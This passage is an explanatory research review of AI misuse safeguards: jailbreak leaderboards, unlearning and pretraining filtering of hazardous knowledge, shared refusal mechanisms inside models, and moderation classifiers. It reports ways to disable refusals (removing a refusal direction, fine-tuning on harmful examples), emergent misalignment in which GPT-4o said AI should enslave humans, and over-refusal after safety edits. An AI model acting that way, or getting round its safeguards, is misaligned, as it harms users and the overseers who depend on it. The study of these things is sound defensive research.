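The results may be out of date for SpaceXAI's latest models. Grok 4.7 ranks third in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, an undated security index from a commercial vendor. That index doesn't separate harm domains, so it can't show whether the company has extended its biology protection or improved the model more generally.

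### From the tested domains to the others

Developers already prioritize all five domains in FAR.AI's test, which contains no requests about romance scams, stalking or harassment. Timm and colleagues still argue that because developers have worked hardest on biological weapons and cyberattacks, a model whose safeguards fail there is probably vulnerable in other domains too.

The argument is reasonable if protection mostly follows effort, as the UK institute also believes. But it has to start from the domain that a developer defends best, which differs between companies. Gemini and Grok were weak in cyber, a harm domain on almost every developer's list, but stronger in biology. Both companies seem to have blocked far less in cyber than in biology.

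Developer effort also isn't the only influence on how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. A harm with almost no legitimate uses could be easy to refuse even if no developer ranks it among the most severe. So weakness in four prioritized domains makes weakness in fraud more likely but doesn't prove it. The inference seems fairly safe for fraud because many legitimate texts resemble it, such as marketing emails and debt collection letters.

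The converse fails more clearly, since strong protection in a prioritized domain is little evidence of protection elsewhere. A developer can build that protection from safeguards that work only in that domain. The counterexamples are Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the model whose safeguards the UK institute took five hours to break in biology and ten minutes in other domains. For the same reason, the clean results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are not evidence that either model resists attempts to use it for fraud.

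FAR.AI also argues that attackers stopped by one model could switch to another. Its prices show that they would have an alternative in four of the five domains, but not how many would switch. Switching models for the same purpose is more plausible than switching crimes. Gleave chose the domains partly because they correspond to different groups of people, and someone building ransomware is not usually also building bombs. In biology, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for any of the four main models, so an attacker limited to those models and these techniques would gain little by switching. Switching to a model with openly available weights could help more, since FAR.AI reports that it has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

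The leaderboard comes with FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art protection so that no known or easily found version of the listed attacks reliably extracts dangerous help in the five domains. FAR.AI considers this achievable because other companies already use the necessary defences. It recommends monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activations, filtering inputs and outputs separately, and training the model to give developers' instructions priority over users'. That training could help in any domain, but the monitors and filters cover only the subjects they are set up to detect. A developer could therefore meet the standard with well-built filters for the five domains without improving its protection against scams.

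## Removing one domain's knowledge from a model

The safeguards described so far leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to stop users from getting it out. A developer can instead try to produce a model that lacks the knowledge, so that even a successful jailbreak would extract little. That would help against many kinds of jailbreak, but only in the domain whose knowledge was removed. In published experiments, removal has often made the model worse at harmless subjects close to the target, and there is little evidence that it protects against other hazards.

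In unlearning, engineers train a finished model further so that it handles a forget set badly and a retain set as before. The forget set is text about the subject they want to remove, and the retain set is text about what the model should keep. These two sets determine the boundary of the removed domain. In data filtering, engineers use a keyword list or classifier to pick out documents to discard before training. The boundary then depends on the filter's rules and how readily it discards a document.

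### Unlearning with WMDP and RMU

Researchers often measure hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), one of the tests Anthropic ran on its biology classifiers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced it together with an unlearning method. The revised version has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, each with four possible answers. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the specialists who wrote the questions asked about topics that lead up to it, are closely related to it or form part of it. A model with a low score therefore probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into useful help.

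The unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes a model's internal activations. On the forget set it pushes them towards a large random vector that later layers can't make sense of. On the retain set it keeps them close to what they were. RMU adjusts the weights to minimize

average of ‖h′(forget text) − c·u‖² + α × average of ‖h′(retain text) − h(retain text)‖²,

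where h and h′ are the activations before and after unlearning, u is a random direction fixed at the start, c controls how large the activations become, and α controls how strongly the method protects the retain set.

Li and colleagues removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge together. They did not remove chemistry knowledge because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability, so chemistry is a useful test of whether the removal affects other domains. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the removal, where guessing would score 25%. The last five rows come from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects.

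| Subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (unlearned) | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity (unlearned) | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| Hazardous chemistry | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
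| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| All MMLU subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The models' scores on hazardous chemistry questions hardly changed. The largest drop, on Yi-34B, was about 13 questions out of 408, and the same model lost more in ordinary college biology. All three models lost much of their knowledge of computer security, and two fell to the level of guessing in introductory virology. Virology students would therefore have lost far more help than people asking about chemical weapons.

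The retain set probably explains much of this damage. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts for it, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because the model tended to relearn what it had just lost from texts too similar to the forget set. With so little virology in the retain set, almost nothing in the training objective preserved the model's knowledge of the subject.

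Selective synaptic dampening, one of the older methods tried on Zephyr-7B, reduced the model's hazardous chemistry score from 45.8% to 33.8%. That removed 58% of its score above chance, but the method also removed 53% of the above-chance score for general knowledge and only 35% of that for hazardous biology, the knowledge it was meant to remove. A lower score in an adjacent hazardous domain can simply mean that the whole model has got worse.

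There is better evidence that RMU generalizes within biology. Li and colleagues kept 122 biology questions out of the benchmark because they were too sensitive to publish. The unlearned model did about as badly on these as on the public questions. This is encouraging, but the private questions came from the same writing process as the public ones, whose source papers were in the forget set.

The WMDP benchmark has weaknesses that affect later work too. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that human raters judged 20 of 128 sampled WMDP cybersecurity questions not to test dangerous knowledge. Some of the apparent success at removing cybersecurity knowledge may therefore be a loss of harmless knowledge. *UnlearningSoup* (2026), which still uses Zephyr-7B, combines only biology and cybersecurity in its summary score for forgetting, so removing chemistry knowledge wouldn't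 change the score.

### Filtering before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They used a language model to extract key terms from WMDP's biology forget set. Their strong filter discarded any document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase. A weaker version had a classifier review the flagged documents in the final phase, and removed 4.96% of them there. The full filtering pipeline used less than 1% of the training compute.

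Researchers found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so they built harder versions of the test. In one version, the model couldn't compare the possible answers, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

A model that had lost only the facts could still have used tricks like the one that scored 46%, yet the RMU models scored between 31% and 34%. RMU may therefore be disrupting how a model processes biology questions in general, which would also help explain the damage to virology.

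Anthropic tried filtering for all the CBRN domains at once. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored training documents with a small classifier built in the same way as the company's constitutional classifiers. They trained pairs of models on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered text. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, because they count only the margin above guessing:

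(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67.

At that setting they found no significant loss in general knowledge, natural science, code or prose. When they filtered more aggressively, performance fell most on harmless chemistry and biology.

The result is hard to extend to a frontier model. The test model was described only as "medium" in size, and even its unfiltered version knew little of the hazardous material, scoring less than nine points above chance. The combined score also doesn't show whether the filter worked equally well for each kind of weapon.

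Harmful documents are difficult to separate from harmless ones, as one of Anthropic's negative results shows. A large model prompted with written rules was the best of six classification methods at sorting synthetic documents into these two groups. But when the researchers added it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

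A finer filter seems to do less damage to knowledge of neighbouring subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. As a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced biology ability less than removing documents did. The largest model scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable drop in biology.

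After filtering, the model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were filtered instead, the figure was about 1/30. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, so the method may work better at larger scales. Medicine and biology overlap a great deal, so this is good evidence that a developer can remove one subject without ruining a related one. It is weaker evidence about weapons, where the dangerous and harmless versions of a topic may be closer together.

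### Putting knowledge in removable weights

A data filter lets through any text on a subject that it fails to recognize. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to reduce this problem, which confines knowledge of the subject to a small part of the network and deletes that part after training. The researchers trained their main model, which had 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology. Articles labelled as biology, about 3.7% of the text, could change only the reserved weights.

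Once those weights had begun to specialize, unlabelled text on the same subject also changed mainly those weights. The researchers measured this by removing Spanish from a smaller model trained on English and Spanish. When they left about 144 million tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, unlabelled, the rest of the network learned only as much from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it.

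The biology experiments compared the method with two filters. The narrow filter removed only biology articles, and the broad one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any given level of general ability, deleting the removable weights eliminated more biology knowledge than either filter did. However, the model needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance.

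In medicine, chemistry and environment, the new method did less damage than the broad filter but more than the narrow one. Even the narrow filter, which kept articles on these subjects in the training data, left the model worse at them than an unfiltered model. Knowing some biology evidently helps a model with related subjects. However, the experiment measured only how well small models predicted text, so it provides no direct evidence about hazardous chemistry.

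*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects in one model. The researchers trained a model of 800 million parameters with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, each of which a developer can switch on or off after training. Switching a module off worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and the model kept its knowledge of the subjects whose modules stayed on. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the loss in removed subjects grew with model size, while the loss in retained subjects stayed small.

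This experiment is the most direct evidence that a developer can remove a model's knowledge of one sensitive domain and leave its knowledge of another intact. It is also evidence against expecting protection in one domain to spread to others. However, the four subjects have little in common. Virology and chemistry would have been harder to separate, but the experiment had no chemistry module.

The design would suit trusted access. A vetted virologist could use the model with its virology module on, while the public used it with the module off. One training run produced five such versions, whereas data filtering would have required a separate run for each.

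### How long removal lasts

Researchers have repeatedly recovered knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. Removal during training has proved more durable. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained on filtered data substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that this is more than ten times what earlier post-training methods could withstand. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text was enough to quickly undo the post-training methods they tested, but it had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

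Shilov and colleagues compared the approaches in their Wikipedia model by how much biology text it took to restore normal performance in biology:

| Method | Biology text needed (tokens) |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Narrow filter | 85 million |
| Broad filter | 92 million |
| Removable weights | 92 million |

The last figure may slightly overstate how well the removable weights work, because that model was also a little worse in general. When the researchers adjusted for this, the later part of its recovery looked much like recovery under the narrow filter.

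In the newest result, *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the main training data and periodically trained the model to predict such text badly. To reach an unfiltered model's performance, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as a model trained with filtering alone.

Durability matters most for models with openly available weights, which anyone can retrain. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms, but they expect good training data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. For a closed model, durability is mainly useful as evidence, because knowledge that returns slowly during retraining was probably missing and not just suppressed. Anthropic's filtering experiment didn't include a retraining test.

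### Protection or damage

Most of the spillover in these experiments affected subjects that share material with the target, whether or not those subjects are dangerous. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a likely reason. Hazardous and harmless tasks use much of the same vocabulary and reasoning, so changes meant for one also affect the other through the weights they share.

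The problem may be worse in cybersecurity than in biology. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that marks hazardous text during training instead of removing it. The method needed only general text to preserve the model's other abilities in the biology case, but the researchers had to add harmless security documents for cybersecurity. Ordinary security knowledge is closer to the hazardous material, so the model would otherwise have tended to refuse too much. OpenAI and Anthropic have similarly struggled to block attackers without blocking defenders. *PreUnlearn* (2026) proposes separately predicting the damage to knowledge in the same domain and in distant domains before unlearning begins. A developer could then reject a forget set that would do too much harm.

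Whether a loss of knowledge counts as protection or damage depends partly on who draws the boundary. Li and colleagues treated the drop in introductory virology as a flaw because they wanted to keep that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their test of harmless biology because it overlapped too much with the hazardous questions. Their test therefore wouldn't detect a loss of basic virology that the first study would count as damage. Both views are defensible, because medical students and people trying to grow a dangerous virus both need the basics.

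Spillover into hazardous chemistry would be a clearer case of protection, but RMU produced almost none. The broad Wikipedia filter did weaken the model's knowledge of chemistry, but it also deleted chemistry articles, so the developer had in effect included chemistry among the domains to remove.

Removing knowledge is less useful against harms such as fraud and harassment. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which filtering toxic or generally harmful text didn't reliably make models safer, and sometimes made them easier to attack. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Researchers have also reduced compliance with harmful requests without removing any knowledge. If the distinction between facts and tendencies is right, filtering would do little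 against romance scams, because a scammer needs fluent, persuasive writing, and a developer can't filter that out without ruining the model.

### When the information comes from outside

A model without stored knowledge of a subject can still read about it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by writing 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and giving the models each abstract along with its question. The filtered models did well, because filtering had removed the facts but left the general ability to understand and use a passage. Shilov and colleagues expect models with removable weights to keep this ability too.

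Circuit breaking, which is applied after training and disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, gave better protection. Models trained with it resisted answering correctly even when the abstract contained the answer. It also worked well alongside filtering, though none of the defences withstood every combination of attacks in the study. RMU also disrupts processing, so it might behave similarly, but Li and colleagues didn't test it with supplied text.

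O'Brien and colleagues argue that information supplied to a filtered model is a limited threat, since a person who can find the right passage with a search tool could read it without the model. This argument is persuasive when the answer is in one abstract, but less so when a model can search hundreds of papers, work out which ones matter and combine them, which is expert work that an untrained person can't do. Filtering may therefore protect less as models get better at research.

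A developer that controls access could make use of the same weakness. It could filter sensitive material out of training, then give vetted users a version connected to a database of that material and everyone else the model without the database.

### Use in leading models

Filtering is common among leading developers, but they publish little about it. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier labs do some basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues found several public mentions of it in 2025, but none gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, or how well it worked.

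OpenAI said it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of the open-weight model it released in 2025. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, pointed to hints from OpenAI that the closed model GPT-4o had some filtering too. She was unsure how much filtering closed developers do, calling them "incredibly secretive". Anthropic didn't say in its account of the 2025 experiment whether it uses the filter for Claude. There is no public sign that any leading closed model uses unlearning or removable weights against misuse.

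*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes data filtering as the preferred safeguard among developers of specialized biology models. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

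Anthropic and OpenAI have evidently left a great deal of dual-use knowledge in their frontier models, whatever filtering they do. Both companies' trusted access programmes work by loosening the safeguards on models that already have this knowledge.

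## Whether different kinds of harm share parts inside a model

A developer can remove a model's knowledge of virology and leave its knowledge of cybersecurity almost intact, so the two must be stored fairly separately. A model's willingness to help with harm may be organized differently. If the model uses the same internal parts to handle every harmful request, training it to resist one kind of harm should also protect against others, but if each kind has its own parts, developers will have to work on them one at a time. Researchers have studied this mostly in small open models, whose weights they can inspect and change. They have found that different kinds of harm share many parts, but that some parts are specific to particular harms.

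### Deleting the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the individual weights that a model needs to write harmful answers. They collected harmful answers to 412 requests from a copy of each model whose refusals no longer worked. For each weight W they then calculated

importance = W × ∂L/∂W,

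averaged over the examples, where L measures how unlikely the model finds the harmful answer. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero would make the answer less likely, so the weight was helping to produce it.

Many of these weights also matter for ordinary language. The researchers therefore scored every weight again on harmless tasks, this time ignoring the sign, and spared the most important ones. If H is the set of weights that contribute most to harmful answers and B is the set that matter most for harmless tasks, the weights to delete are

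S = H − B,

or everything in H that is not also in B. The researchers chose the sizes of H and B by trial on separate data. S came to about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, which in a model with 8 billion parameters is 40,000 to 80,000 weights.

The main experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. With refusals disabled, deleting the weights reduced an automated harmfulness score by 92% to 97% and lowered accuracy on trivia questions by no more than ten percentage points. Against five other kinds of attack, the harmfulness score fell by between 32% and more than 99%. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

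To test whether different kinds of harm share parts of a model, Orgad and colleagues used five categories: adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. They identified weights using one category and measured the effect on another, after excluding requests that belonged to both. When testing malware against privacy, for example, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data. An AI model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

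For almost every pair of harm categories, deleting the weights identified using one category substantially reduced harmful answers in the other. Deleting the malware weights, for example, also impaired the model's ability to produce hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped considerably with each other but had almost no overlap with the weights for answering trivia questions.

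This is strong evidence that the five harms depend on some of the same weights. However, the five did not include fraud, and none was devoted to biological or chemical weapons.

The deleted weights are necessary for producing harmful answers but not sufficient, because a model that keeps only these weights stops working altogether. Deleting them also made the models' responses to harmless questions more cautious. Llama's refusal rate on ordinary questions about financial advice rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of these questions, though they often apologized first.

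After the deletion, further training on a few harmful examples largely restored the behaviour, so the knowledge had evidently stayed in the model. Some of the new answers, though, had the format of harmful instructions without much usable content. Orgad and colleagues present the method as a way to study models, not as a defence ready for use.

Safety training seems to separate these weights from the ones that ordinary tasks need. Orgad and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B after successive stages of training. After the model had learned from example answers, deleting the weights could reduce harmfulness by only 38.5%, with refusals disabled and the same ten-point limit on lost accuracy. After a later stage, in which the model learned to prefer acceptable answers to harmful ones, deletion reduced harmfulness by 94.1%. The separation was also clearer in larger models, the largest of which had 32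 billion parameters.

The result may not apply to domain-scoped training. Safety training normally covers many kinds of harm at once, and this breadth may produce the shared weights. A model trained to refuse only biological weapons requests might not develop them.

### One refusal direction or several

Other researchers have studied activations instead of weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared models' average activations on harmful and harmless instructions to find a direction, which is a pattern of change across a model's activations. Adding this direction made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it largely disabled refusal of harmful ones. If a single direction does control refusal, then refusal in every harm domain depends on the same step.

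Later work complicates this. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for eleven types of refusal. Any two directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Only some of the eleven types concern harm, while others cover requests that are incomplete or that ask for something the model cannot do. The harm directions were more similar to one another than to the directions for these other types.

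Yet strengthening any of the eleven directions had much the same effect: the model refused more harmful requests and also more harmless ones, until it refused nearly everything. The directions differed mainly in how the model worded its refusals. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into simpler features. They found a small core of features shared by many types of refusal, and a larger set specific to one or a few types.

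Models do seem to have something like a common control for refusal across different kinds of harm. But turning it up is a poor way to protect a model because it doesn't help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is the hard part in dual-use domains.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, looked at how models represent the harm itself. They worked with eleven categories in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each category they found a harm direction v by comparing harmful requests with closely matched harmless ones, such as a request to use a stolen ID to claim someone's tax refund and a request for help filing one's own. They also found a general harm direction g, scaled to length 1, from all the categories together. They then subtracted the shared part:

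category residual = v − (v · g) g.

For the hate-and-violence and adult-content categories, adding this residual to a harmless request often made the model classify the request as harmful. This would not happen if harm were entirely general, because the residual would then contain only the topic. The effect was smaller for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation, and weak or close to zero for the other five categories, which included malware and fraud. The ranking of categories was similar in all three models.

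Once the shared harm signal was removed, little remained that marked fraud as harmful, so these models may recognize fraud mainly through that signal. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes general training will protect against fraud. Adding a category residual also tended to strengthen the general harm signal in later layers, as would be expected if signals for particular harms fed into a common one.

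Recognizing harm and refusing to help are still different things. In the Qwen model, the residual for hate and violence raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse 1% of harmless requests. The residual for illegal activity raised judgements of harm by 5.1 points but made it refuse 7.1% of them.

Two other studies also found a mix of shared and specific parts. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Yeo and colleagues found refusal features shared by several harm categories, though the effect of disabling them varied by category. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), disabling features linked to one type of refusal mainly affected that type. That study tested one model and two types of refusal, one of which was refusing to reveal the developer's instructions, so it provides little evidence about differences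 between harm domains.

### Harmful training that spreads

Training can also show whether domains are connected, since a change made in one may appear in another. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 and again in *Nature* in 2026. After they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began to give malicious advice and to say that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to code. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers on unrelated tasks rose from zero to about 20%.

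Orgad and colleagues found shared weights behind emergent misalignment too, using training data on bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice. When they deleted weights identified using one subject and then trained the model on another, the misalignment often spread less, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour. But deleting the weights they had removed to prevent harmful answers did much less to prevent emergent misalignment. A model that gives ordinary users bad advice seems to have a different problem from one that helps a criminal, so emergent misalignment is only indirect evidence about misuse.

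The effect may also be less robust than it first appeared. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports cases in which researchers could avoid the effect by stopping training once the model had made 75% to 87% of its progress on the narrow task.

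Evidence about refusals is more relevant to misuse. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on three sets of 300 harmful examples, two about code and one about harm in general. All three sets weakened the model's refusal of harmful coding requests, and the general set weakened it most. After training on the general set, between 92% and 98% of the harmful requests in three coding tests succeeded. The general set may have included some requests about hacking, and the study compared the sets on only one model. Even so, training on examples from the coding domain was not necessary to severely weaken refusals in that domain.

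Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) made the comparison in both directions in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*. They trained two models to stop refusing either cybersecurity requests or requests in a broad category they called safety, drawn from general tests of harmful requests, and then measured refusals in other domains. The table gives the percentage of test prompts refused.

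| Domain tested | Mistral: original | Mistral: cyber refusals removed | Mistral: safety refusals removed | Qwen: original | Qwen: cyber refusals removed | Qwen: safety refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 93 | 10 | 13 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 37 | 98 | 91 | 18 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71 |
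| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 9.5 | 32 | 32 | 25 |

Removing cyber refusals had little effect outside cybersecurity, apart from a large drop in safety refusals in Mistral. Removing safety refusals had a much wider effect and almost eliminated cyber refusals as well. Mistral's activations showed a similar pattern before the training. The cybersecurity direction most resembled activations for safety requests, while the safety direction overlapped with every other domain.

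### Whether protection spreads in the same way

Even if harmful training spreads, protective training may not, because a shared part can be easy to damage and still be of limited use for building protection.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request only if it recognizes the harm, with probability k, and then acts on that recognition, with probability s. The chance of refusal is k × s. Suppose also that s is the same in every domain but k varies. In an invented example, s is 0.95, and k is 0.95 for biology and 0.5 for disguised fraud. The model then refuses about 90% of harmful biology requests and 48% of disguised fraud requests.

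If harmful training lowers s to 0.1, refusals fall to about 10% in biology and 5% in fraud, whichever domain the training data came from. If protective training raises s to 1, fraud refusals rise only from 48% to 50%. If the developer teaches the model to recognize more disguised biology requests, fraud refusals don't change.

The distinction between recognition and refusal is less tidy in real models, but Tian and colleagues' results support it. After harmful training, attacks on the models succeeded more than 96% of the time, yet the models' activations still contained enough information to separate harmful cyber requests from harmless ones almost perfectly.

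The more useful experiments train protection on some harms and measure it on others. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, did this with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful text. They divided their training data into six harm categories, trained a separate version of Llama-3-8B on each and attacked every version in all six. Each version was well protected in the category it had trained on. Its protection in other categories depended largely on how close they were to that one. Training on the broad category of harmful and illegal activities carried over better than training on cybercrime. Protection was less sensitive to the choice of category in Mistral-7B, a second model.

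In both Zou and colleagues' results for protection and Mushtaq and colleagues' results for damage, changes made with broad data spread further than changes made with cyber data. This is evidence against the idea that work on a short list of domains will produce general robustness, because the domains on those lists are narrow by design. But neither study trained a model on biological weapons alone.

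A smaller experiment had a more favourable result. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers built a defence that screens training data for parts likely to make a model less safe. They left privacy violations out of the harmful examples used to build it, then added such violations to the data it screened. A model trained on the screened data stayed much safer than one trained without the defence. The defence generalized to an unseen harm, but it protects against bad training data, not users' attacks.

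In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), researchers used only harmful political prompts to train models to refuse. In the strongest configuration, the rate of unsafe behaviour on broader safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%. But the same model wrongly refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of excessive refusal, up from 2%. The researchers concluded that they could not separate the gain in safety from the rise in false refusals.

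The model does not seem to have become completely indiscriminate, since refusing a random 74% of all requests would have lowered the unsafe rate only to about 7%. However, the harmless prompts in XSTest resemble harmful ones, so a model that refuses anything faintly suspicious could produce both figures without getting better at recognizing other harms. Adding harmless political prompts that were very close to the harmful ones reduced false refusals on held-out political prompts from 33% to 4%, while correct refusals fell from 92% to 88%. The transfer to other harms would be much more convincing if it persisted after these prompts were added.

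Attempts to repair damaged models also give mixed results. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) suppressed emergent misalignment with a small number of correct answers, even when these came from a different domain than the bad ones. But Rao and colleagues found that such rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Mushtaq and colleagues often restored lost refusals only partly, even when they added examples from the affected domains. In Mistral, cyber refusals returned to their original level, but refusals of biased requests rose only from 39.5% to 56.5%, compared with 96.5% before the damage.

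Finished models often refuse some kinds of harmful requests more reliably than others, which also suggests that protection doesn't spread freely between harms. According to *aiXamine* (2026), Grok 3 scored above 90 in two safety categories of one test and below 70 in three others, and its successor only partly closed the gaps.

### Why classifiers do not inherit the shared parts

If different kinds of harm share parts inside a model, this helps only safeguards that change or use those parts. A separate safety classifier that reads only the text of an exchange doesn't benefit from how the main model represents harm, because it has its own weights and learns from its own examples. Anthropic's chemical weapons classifier was also trained on phishing and ransomware examples labelled harmless, which made it less likely to learn a general notion of harm.

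A linear probe is a less obvious case, because it reads the main model's activations and so has access to whatever harm signal they contain. Suppose the activations for a chemical weapons request are g + c and those for a fraud request are g + f, where g is the shared harm signal and c and f are specific to each domain. A probe with weights w gives the two requests scores that differ by

w · (g + c) − w · (g + f) = w · c − w · f.

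If the developer labels fraud harmless, the shared signal g cancels out, and the probe can separate the two requests only by using c and f. If the developer labels both requests harmful, the probe can use g and may then catch other harms too. The probe's scope therefore depends on the labels, even when the model represents harm in a very general way.

A text classifier can also generalize to new kinds of harm if its training covers enough others. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes one that recognized most of the risk topics left out of its training data, although its accuracy fell to 62.2% on copyright violations.

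## Moderation models faced with harms they were not trained on

Moderation models are safety classifiers that developers publish for others to use, so anyone can test them on harms outside their training. Most cover everyday harms such as harassment, hate speech and fraud, which the leading developers' dedicated classifiers usually leave out.

Moderation models come in two main designs. The older one learns a fixed set of categories. According to *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026), Meta's Llama Guard established this approach in 2023, and Google's ShieldGemma and several others followed it. Developers collect thousands of safe and unsafe examples, label them according to a policy and train the classifier on the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer the rules from the examples. Developers therefore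 have to retrain it when the rules change.

The newer design takes a written policy as part of its input each time it runs, so an operator can change the rules by editing the text. Some models combine the two designs, such as the one in *SingGuard* (2026), which has more than 80 built-in risk types but lets operators narrow them, widen them or add new ones.

### RSafe and the missing category

*RSafe* (Zheng, Ji et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness of fixed categories with a question from a public safety test. The question asks how to live rent-free in an abandoned lodge at a ski resort without anyone noticing. The test labels this as criminal planning, but ShieldGemma classified it as safe. ShieldGemma's developers had trained it on only four categories: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit information.

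RSafe is a 7-billion-parameter model that works through a list of categories before giving a verdict. Zheng and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 public examples with a list of 18 categories, which an operator can replace. They then tested it on WildGuardTest, a held-out set of prompts with different categories, once using RSafe's own list and once using the test's.

The scores below are F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful:

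F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| Model | Plain prompts | Disguised prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.595 | 0.314 | 0.482 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.872 | 0.609 | 0.772 |
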